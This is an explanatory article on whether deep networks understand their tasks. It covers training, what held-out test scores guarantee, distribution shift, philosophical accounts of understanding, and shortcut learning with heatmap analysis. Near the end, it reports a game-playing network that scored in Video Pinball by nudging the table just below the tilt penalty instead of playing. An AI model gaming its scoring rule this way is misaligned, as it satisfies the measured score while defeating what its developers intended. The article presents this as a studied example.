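# Whether deep networks understand their tasks, and how their reliability can be assessed

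## How deep networks are trained and what a test score guarantees

A deep network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech, predict the shapes of proteins, answer examination questions and write software. They match or outperform human experts on a growing range of professional and scientific tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. As of late 2025, the same systems still made mistakes on simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

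Researchers disagree about what such a record shows. Some hold that a network could not do so well without understanding its subject, while others hold that it recombines fragments of its training data with no grasp of what they mean. A more practical question is how often a network will be right once people depend on it, and how anyone could know beforehand. Progress on either question requires knowing how developers make and test networks.

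### A function fitted to examples

A network is a mathematical function, a rule that turns an input into an output. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes it as $f_\theta : X \to Y$, where $X$ might be the set of possible photographs and $Y$ the labels "cat" and "not a cat". The parameters $\theta$ are a long list of numbers that determine which output goes with which input. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of the field, compare these numbers, also called weights, to knobs on a machine.

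The function is a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear step, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks for images, the early layers typically learn during training to respond to edges and the later ones to parts of familiar objects, without engineers designing these features.

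Training began with a much simpler machine, the Perceptron. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1957 to sort images into two classes, as Hardt and Recht (2021) describe in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. It read an image through 400 light sensors, multiplied each reading by a coefficient and added up the results. If the total was positive, it assigned the image to one class, and otherwise to the other. When it chose the wrong class, it corrected its coefficients slightly.

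Modern training refines the same idea. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the error. It then calculates how the error would change if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a network with a single weight $w = 2$ that multiplies its input by $w$ gives 6 for the input 3. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9 and its slope with respect to $w$ is −18, so raising $w$ lowers the error. Subtracting 0.01 times the slope from $w$ raises it to 2.18, which brings the output to 6.54 and the squared error down to about 6.05. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over batch after batch, until the average error stops falling. It can arrive at any weights that lower the error, and it does not require that the resulting network understand the task.

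A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

"Large" refers to the number of parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete report from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest learned to predict tokens by training on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it machine-generated. Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the survey *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

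After training a model to predict the next token, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One result is the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. Reasoning skills appeared in an early "discovery" phase and became more precise in a later phase.

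The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained away the clues that did not fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose a coffee bean. But one of its steps is muddled, describing the pencil and the candle as good fits and then giving a reason why they are not. Written steps improve answers considerably on hard problems, but a right answer does not prove that every step was sound.

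An agent is a model that acts through tools. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it access to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, and the model repeatedly plans, acts and looks at the result. The K2 Team trained its largest model for this work by having it act in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), use search engines and interact with simulated users, while a verifier scored the outcomes. By mid-2026, developers were evaluating their leading models mainly on long tasks of this kind instead of on single questions.

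### What a held-out score supports

A low error on the training examples does not show whether a network has found a pattern or memorised the examples. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled data. The networks reproduced the labels perfectly, although there was no pattern to find. Networks of the same kind trained on real labels did well on both the training examples and new ones.

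Developers separate the two with a held-out test set, which contains examples they keep out of training and use to estimate how well the network does on new cases of the same kind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the convention to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA adopted it. In 1966, two leading researchers, Minsky and Papert, had asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Two decades later, DARPA officials still had trouble judging whether the field had advanced, so the agency had reason to want a simple measure of progress.

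What the score supports is narrow and exact. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start from the average error on the $n$ test examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, in the simplest case. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)$, the average over the whole distribution, that is, over all the cases that could turn up, weighted by how often they do. The first number is a sound estimate of the second if the test examples are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and if there are enough of them. These conditions are sufficient, and weaker ones will sometimes do. But the estimate concerns further cases from the same distribution and no others. This is the same-distribution guarantee.

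Suppose a hospital has a network that answers yes-or-no questions about patients' records. Staff draw 1,000 questions at random from those its doctors typed last year, none of which the developers used in training, and the network gets 950 right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population of questions, so the ordinary statistics of surveys apply. With $p = 0.95$ and $n = 1000$, the standard error is

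$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

and the 95% interval, $p \pm 1.96$ standard errors, runs from 93.6% to 96.4%. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the network's true accuracy on that population. The Wilson formula, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning test, uses for its error bars, gives 93.5% to 96.2%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

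The independence of the questions matters more. If a dozen questions concern the same patient, one confusing record can make all twelve answers wrong, and 1,000 questions grouped this way provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. A threefold increase would widen the hospital's interval to roughly 91% to 99%.

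An accuracy of 95%, even if estimated perfectly, is compatible with different patterns of error. The network might always get the same 5% of questions wrong and the rest right, or it might have a 5% chance of error on every question and fail on different ones each time. Both cases give the same expected score and the same confidence interval. A doctor could learn which questions to avoid in the first case but not in the second. To tell the cases apart, one would have to ask each question several times.

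The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases the hospital sampled. It lapses under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a network and those it meets in use. Even a change of wording can be such a shift. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight language models on rephrased versions of the same problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a model called Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4%. It solved 99.2% of the problems under at least one phrasing but only 38.2% under every phrasing. The lower figure is a severe measure because one mistake on any phrasing counts as failure. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of ten phrasings would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The result therefore shows that success on one wording is weak evidence of success on the next, though it does not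 show that a typical rewording cuts accuracy by more than half.

Patients, equipment and staff habits differ from one hospital to another. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that held-back test data from the original hospital shares these conditions with the training data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* pooled studies of systems that predict death and other outcomes in intensive care, and compared their AUROC in internal tests and at new hospitals. The AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was on average only 0.037 lower at new hospitals, but the changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

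The average is therefore a poor guide to any one system. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on another hospital's images, and a speech model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on unfamiliar groups of speakers. An overall figure can also hide which kind of error increased. In one case from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a network tested on older trauma patients caught as many true cases as before, but the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

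The same problem arises with next year's questions, even within one hospital, because new drugs, new forms and a new mix of patients can all change the distribution. Last year's sample contains no evidence about changes that had not yet happened. To apply the 95% figure to next year, the hospital must assume that the relevant patterns will hold steady, and must keep checking that assumption.

Such changes affect models' rankings less than their absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an attempt by Recht and colleagues to recreate ImageNet, a famous set of labelled photographs, by following the original collection method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions changed language models' accuracy but largely preserved their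 ranking. Test scores therefore help a researcher compare designs, but they are weaker evidence of a model's failure rate, which a hospital needs to know.

### Scoring well, understanding, reliability and trust

People often confuse four questions: whether a system scores well, understands, is reliable, and should be trusted. A score is a result on a particular set of cases. According to Freeborn, understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in the subject, though philosophers dispute the definition. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does its task under the conditions of use.

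Reliability and understanding can occur separately. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers correctly without understanding what a number is. A doctor at the end of a night shift may understand thoroughly how a drug acts and why the dose depends on weight, and still put the decimal point in the wrong place. Testing her understanding would not reveal how often she makes such errors at that hour, and counting the calculator's errors would not reveal whether it understands arithmetic.

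Trustworthiness also depends on the purpose. A system is trustworthy if it has the properties, including reliability, that justify depending on it for a stated use. The hospital's network might be good enough to find records that a clerk then checks, but nowhere near good enough to set doses unsupervised. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that justifying a rule for acting on a model's outputs requires more than good performance. One must also show that the rule reflects the real costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and does no wider harm, none of which follows from accuracy. People's trust in a system also doesn't closely match its trustworthiness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users accept wrong outputs because the system presents them fluently and confidently.

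Even if reliability is what matters in use, understanding is relevant because a test score's guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the test. For example, one program might add three-digit numbers by looking them up in a stored table of every such sum, and another by carrying digits from column to column. Both would score 100% on any test of three-digit sums, but only the second would work on four-digit numbers. Someone who knew which method a program used could predict whether it would work on four-digit numbers, which no number of three-digit tests could show.

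People have those grounds with a calculator because engineers designed its circuit to do arithmetic and can explain why it will work on sums that nobody has tried. Nobody designed the weights of a deep network in that way. Freeborn argues that if a network has learned the regularities of its subject, we should expect it to predict well on new cases that are relevantly similar. A network that is accurate only within the narrow range of its training data may fail catastrophically outside it.

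People read test results with the same hope. Kearns observes that users care less about a system's score on one mathematics test than about whether it can do mathematics, because that ability decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Inferring the ability from the score requires evidence of construct validity, which means evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Even real understanding would be a reason to expect success on untested cases but not a guarantee, because it may cover only part of a subject, and a system that has it can still make mistakes, as the tired doctor does.

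## What would count as understanding a task

A program that looks up three-digit sums in a table gives the same answers to those sums as a program that adds by carrying digits. Many people would say that only the second understands addition. Others would say that neither does, because neither knows what a number is. Still others would say that both do, because understanding a subject is just answering questions about it well. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended all three views, and they disagree about what evidence matters.

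In a 2022 survey, 480 natural-language processing researchers answered whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, trace the split to three questions. The first is whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in a system that only relates words to other words. The second is whether such systems form anything like the concepts people think with. The third is whether, if they do not, correlations on an enormous scale could serve the same function.

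### Symbols without meaning

The best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding is a thought experiment by Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would infer, without being told, that he did not eat it, and the program could make similar inferences.

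Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks.

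The argument extends to deep networks, even though nobody writes their rules by hand. After training, a person could in principle carry out a network's multiplications and additions on paper without knowing what the text was about. If the network used a trillion weights for every token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 30,000 years to process one token.

A common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so there would be nothing left that could understand it.

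Supporters of the systems reply can deny that last step, because a process inside a person might have properties that the person lacks. They can also point out that a component's ignorance proves little about the whole. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes a thought experiment in which David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. Cole concluded that the neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, and that they would be wrong. This weakens Searle's inference but does not show that the room understands. Showing that would require a positive argument, and Searle complains that his critics offer only the fact that the answers are right.

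No behavioural test could decide between the two sides, because the thought experiment stipulates that the behaviour is perfect. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. He argues that another machine would need the brain's causal powers, which a program alone cannot supply. He later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and of intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness.

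Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a narrower objection in 2020, arguing that a system trained only to predict text learns the form of language but not its meaning. A 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that they mimic competence without grasping what they produce. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the point with the word "tickle". A person connects the word to a sensation, while a language model can connect it only to other words. Unlike the Chinese room, this argument leaves open whether a network with different training, perhaps in a robot's body, could understand.

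One reply is that part of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. This is plausible for "prime number" or for "bishop" in chess, and less so for "tickle". If this is right, text contains some meaning for a network to learn. Another reply, from Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*, is that people misunderstand optimisation when they infer from the simplicity of next-token prediction that networks merely memorise. An objective determines which outputs count as good, but not how a network arrives at them. Doing a sum helps to predict the last line of its working, so a network could learn to do sums, but showing that a particular network has learned this requires separate evidence.

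The premise about text has also become less accurate, since many leading models now process images and audio. But an image of someone being tickled is not the sensation of being tickled, so an objection based on bodily experience still applies.

Experiments can show how a lack of experience limits a model. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to change its answer. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many errors on such altered stories disappeared when the text spelled out what the change implied, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. The original failures fit the view that text-trained models lack some ordinary knowledge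 of the world. However, adding a sentence of text was enough to correct many of them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that text can convey no meaning at all.

### The giant lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. It would pass any conversational test of that length just by looking up its replies. Most people judge that such a machine has no intelligence of its own, so how a system produces its answers must matter as well as what the answers are.

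Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are $1000^{100} = 10^{300}$ sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even three sensible choices for each word would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$ sequences. A model with a few trillion parameters cannot store anywhere near that many.

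An imaginary machine is enough for Block's point about the concept of intelligence, so the impossibility of building one does not refute it. But that impossibility does limit what the argument shows about real networks, because a system that handles far more cases than it can store must be exploiting some regularity in them.

Freeborn makes this idea precise with a measure of compression. A rule $H$ compresses a set of data $D$ if

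$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where $L(D)$ is the number of bits it takes to list the data outright, $L(H)$ is the number it takes to state the rule, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number it takes to record whatever the rule leaves out. Consider addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours: one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. A short program for the rule takes a few hundred bits and leaves no exceptions.

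Compression is not sufficient for understanding, as Freeborn acknowledges. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them has also found a short rule, but the rule is about backgrounds. A real network can also store some answers while computing others, so ruling out a complete table of answers does not rule out a partial one.

### An ability shown across a subject

Some researchers think that looking for anything behind the answers is a mistake. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, follow the pragmatist tradition in philosophy, on which a concept has no meaning beyond its observable consequences. They define understanding in terms of a scope, which is a set of questions with a probability for each. A scoring function $S$ gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A system whose answer to question $q$ is $a(q)$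 understands the scope if

$$\mathbb{E}[S(q,a(q))] \geq PG \quad\text{and}\quad P[S(q,a(q))=0] \leq RID.$$

The first condition is that the average mark reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7. The second is that ridiculous answers are very rare. For example, requiring a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer allows about one ridiculous answer in 2,000. The mark for "I don't know" depends on the question. It is a good answer to whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, but a terrible answer to 1 + 1.

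This definition turns a vague dispute into a measurement, though an expensive one. About 1,000 random questions are often enough to estimate the average mark. But if none of 1,000 answers is ridiculous, the true rate of ridiculous answers could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.03% requires around 10,000 answers with no ridiculous ones. At $10 for a person to mark each answer, the test would cost $100,000, and developers would have to repeat it whenever they retrained the model.

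Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose that half of a scope is multiplication and half is literature, and that the system supplies a correct procedure for multiplying. The tester can then ask only about literature, and each question replaces two to four questions drawn from the whole scope. This works only if the system actually used the procedure and would use it every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask for an exact explanation, such as code or an equation, because language models can produce convincing explanations that are worthless. In 2024 they concluded that language models understood only narrow scopes, such as capital cities. Newer models would need a new test.

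Block's machine would pass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept such results and even count a precise table as an acceptable explanation of an answer. People who share Block's intuition will see this as a reason to reject the definition.

Lapses are also a problem for the definition. If the tired doctor misplaces a decimal point once in 500 prescriptions, she exceeds the limit of one ridiculous answer in 2,000, however well she can explain the doses. The definition permits occasional lapses, and a tester could relax the limit for her, but understanding would still depend on a failure rate. This blurs the difference between not knowing why a dose is right and sometimes writing it down wrongly.

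Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone scores, from competence, which is the underlying ability. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell gave examples of a mismatch in each direction. A student may know the material but freeze in the exam, while another may memorise a textbook solution and fail on a slightly different problem. A test with a broad enough range of problems would expose the second student, but the first would still fail it.

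Mitchell offers no single definition of her own, and in the Quanta Magazine interview she doubted that there is any single notion of real understanding. She mentioned a philosopher who had counted 25 types. She and Krakauer had already argued in 2022 for studying distinct modes of understanding. In the interview, she also said that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then often fail oddly when asked questions about it. She suggested that a system may understand along one dimension and not another, and that deep understanding might mean understanding along many. On this view, one passing grade for a whole subject can hide which dimensions of understanding a system lacks.

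### An internal model of the subject

Freeborn defines understanding by what is inside a system as well as by its answers. A system understands some property of its subject if it meets three conditions:

- It contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the subject instead of storing examples.
- Stable "bridge principles" link the model to the subject. In an image classifier, these include the fixed steps that convert light into pixel values and output scores into a label.
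- The system can use the model to make reliable predictions about the property.

The definition deliberately requires neither consciousness nor the ability to put the model into words, so someone who catches a ball without knowing any physics understands something about how balls move. Understanding in this sense also comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could use his records of the planets to estimate their positions between his observations. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

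Most philosophers accept that understanding comes in degrees, as Wei (2026) points out in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*. Even Searle does: he reports that he understands stories less well in French than in English, and still less well in German. But he insists that a computer's understanding is zero, so accepting that understanding comes in degrees does not settle whether a network has any.

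Addition modulo 113 is a clean test of the account. Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It was soon nearly perfect on those pairs but did badly on the rest. After a long period of further training, its accuracy on the withheld pairs also rose sharply to nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

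He then used a Fourier transform to rewrite the trained network's scores for each possible answer to every pair as a sum of regular waves. Memorised answers would tend to spread across many waves, whereas a rule that depends only on the sum of the two numbers should concentrate on a few. Freeborn found that the scores were concentrated on a few waves. Together with the network's success on withheld pairs, this is strong evidence that it had learned the rule.

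The evidence of compression had to come from the function the network had learned, because the network was large enough to memorise the whole 87,000-bit table. Its layer dimensions imply more than 400,000 weights.

Freeborn expects most networks to be less tidy than this. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often acquire real understanding, but in pieces. A network may use one rule for some inputs and an unrelated rule for others, so a small change in the input can move it from a rule that works to one that fails. Some of its rules may hold only in the training data. Its internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and may mix several of them.

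His explanation is that training rewards low error, which a patchwork of local rules can achieve. Once it does, nothing in the basic objective favours replacing it with a general principle. As an example, he cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general method.

The addition network is better evidence for the explanation than for the claim that fracture is common. Freeborn's training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and earlier experiments found that without it a network can keep memorising indefinitely. The task also has one simple rule to find. Removing the pressure towards simplicity therefore leaves a patchwork, as the hypothesis predicts. But a few small examples cannot establish how often large networks end up that way.

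If the hypothesis is right, it affects how much a test can show. When one rule produces all of a network's answers, a correct answer on one pair is evidence about the others. If the answers come from unrelated rules, each correct answer is evidence only about similar inputs, so a tester needs many more questions to learn as much.

Critics can object that the definition sometimes credits the network with its designer's work. In another of Freeborn's examples, a system trained on Brahe's observations estimated the eccentricity of Mars's orbit at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn had already built in the assumption that Mars orbits the Sun in an ellipse. A version without that assumption only fitted curves to the planet's positions in the sky. He grants that it is debatable whether the understanding belongs to the network or to the larger system around it.

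Others will find the definition too weak. Mitchell and Krakauer associate human understanding with causal models, which let people work out what would happen if they intervened. Freeborn leaves causal understanding for later work. He also sets language models aside because they raise two separate questions: whether a model understands language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world that language describes. His results show that a deep network can meet his conditions, but not whether a chatbot does.

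### What tests could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and others are about how to use a word. The table below makes the difference easier to see by applying the accounts to the same cases. For Leyton-Brown and Shoham, it counts each wrong sum as ridiculous and uses the limit of one in 2,000.

| Case | Searle | Leyton-Brown and Shoham | Freeborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored table of all 12,769 sums | No | Yes | No |
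| The addition network before it generalises | No | No | Little or none |
| The addition network afterwards | No | Yes, if it gets no more than six sums wrong | Yes |
| A doctor who can explain every dose but misplaces a decimal point once in 500 | Yes | No | Yes |

Testing the network on the withheld pairs settles whether it belongs in the second row or the third, and its answers show that it did not just keep memorising. Whether larger networks form concepts is also a factual question, though a harder one. Researchers can ask questions that anyone with the concept should answer correctly, or look for internal states that track the subject and check whether altering them changes the answers. The argument about form and meaning is partly factual too. If text leaves out something important, models that learn only from text should fail in predictable places, as GPT-3.5 did with the transparent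 bag.

By contrast, no experiment could show whether the stored table understands addition, because everyone agrees about what it contains and how it produces its answers. The doctor's case is similar, since the accounts disagree only about whether her slips should count against her understanding or just against her reliability.

How much understanding is enough also depends on the purpose. In an example from Wei, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around may count as understanding the orbit in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar, where the standard is higher. Similarly, two people can accept all the same test results for a language model but disagree about whether it understands its task, because they apply different standards.

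Searle and Freeborn could agree on every measurement of the addition network and still disagree about whether it understands its task, because only Searle requires a mind that knows what the symbols mean.

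## Right answers from the wrong cues

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner would ask him a sum, and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. Hans also answered strangers, so trickery by the owner seemed unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, but nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't know it or stood where Hans couldn't see him. Pfungst concluded that people unintentionally changed their posture when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw the change.

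Asking the horse Clever Hans another thousand sums would have produced the same impressive score, as long as the questioners knew the answers. Pfungst learned more by testing whether the horse was responding to the sum or to the questioner's posture. Posture was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. Deep networks learn shortcuts too, and a network that relies on one can score well without having learned the regularities of its subject.

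### Why training produces shortcuts

Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error, so any cue that predicts the label can end up in use. Suppose a network must output 1 for pictures of horses and −1 for everything else, and has only two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a horse and −1 if not. The second, $x_2$, is 3 if the picture has a certain caption and −3 if not. In the training data, every horse picture has the caption and no other picture does. The output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the squared error on every example is

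$$(1 - w_1 - 3w_2)^2.$$

The slope for $w_2$ is always three times the slope for $w_1$, because the caption gives the stronger signal. If both weights start at zero, training ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The caption then supplies nine tenths of the output, and since the error is zero, training stops increasing the weight on shape. The network therefore rejects a horse without the caption, for which the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and classifies a car with the caption as a horse, because the output is 0.8.

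When several cues predict the label, deep networks tend to learn simple ones, such as a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark. Researchers call this simplicity bias. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that networks tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier, and sometimes even when the shortcut is no easier to learn. Large networks can memorise the few training examples on which the shortcut fails.

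In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used 1,000 artificial images of a small square. The task was to tell whether the square was dark or bright, but in 98% of the images the brightness of the background also predicted the answer. A deep network trained on 800 images classified all of them correctly, including the 16 in which the background predicted the wrong answer. It scored 97.5% on the 200 held-out images, but 51.1% on a test set in which all combinations of square and background were equally common. A network that used only the background would be expected to score 98% on the held-out images and 50% on the balanced set.

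The held-out score was accurate for images from the same source, and the same-distribution guarantee covers only those images. The score could not reveal the shortcut because the held-out images contained the same cue.

Some of these cues exist in the world, and others come from the way people collect data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates both with a program that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background predicts the answer even in new photographs. But if a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird photographs, it would predict the answer in that collection but not elsewhere. Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the task, since the background would be the right cue for identifying habitats. A model can also get answers right because it saw the test questions in training,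 or because it can answer a question about an image from the wording alone.

### The source tag and the pinball table

The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two such programs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that applies a linear classifier to fixed statistics about small patches of an image. The other was a deep network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

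The Fisher vector model found horses almost as well as the deep network. Its average precision, which measures how consistently a program ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 80.45%, compared with 81.60% for the deep network. Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a program's answer. For one photograph, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source.

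About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the tag cannot explain the whole score. The model also relied on hurdles and other surroundings common at riding competitions. Similarly, it recognised boats mainly by water in the lower part of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

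A system can also exploit the scoring rule instead of a cue in the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a deep network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball better than people. The network did not use the flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play. Instead, it nudged the table to move the ball through one switch four times, which earned an extra ball, and then back and forth over another switch to score indefinitely. The nudges were just gentle enough to avoid the game's penalty for tilting the table. A physical machine would have stopped the game after a few strong nudges.

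This is an excellent way to maximise the score in that software, which was all the developers had specified, but a poor way to play pinball. The same kind of training produced a more familiar strategy in Breakout, where the network learned to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks, as skilled human players do. Late in the game, however, it could fail to launch a new ball after losing one, and play resumed only because the program sometimes chose its moves at random.

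### How heatmaps work, and where they mislead

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a program's output score among the pixels of the input. The method works backwards from the last layer to the first. It assigns the whole output score, $f(x)$, to the output neuron as its "relevance". Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Neuron $i$ in the layer below therefore receives

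$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically its activity multiplied by the connecting weight. Each neuron passes on exactly what it received, so the scores of all the pixels $p$ add up to the output: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

For example, suppose the score for "horse" is 10 and two neurons contributed 8 and 2 to it, so they receive relevance 8 and 2. If the first neuron got three quarters of its input from pixel A and a quarter from pixel B, it passes 6 to A and 2 to B. If the second got half its input from B and half from pixel C, it passes 1 to each. A, B and C end up with 6, 3 and 1, which add up to the original 10.

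A person can study a few dozen heatmaps but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups:

1. The program makes a heatmap for each picture of interest and shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size.
2. It calculates how similar each pair is. One common formula is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 if heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ are identical and near 0 if they are very different. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off.
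3. It treats the similarities as links of different strengths and calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes them. Each eigenvalue near zero corresponds to a group with only weak links to the rest. If four are near zero and the fifth is much larger, there are probably four groups.
4. It assigns the heatmaps to groups, and a person looks at each group to work out what its members have in common.

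The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse classifications: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding scenery.

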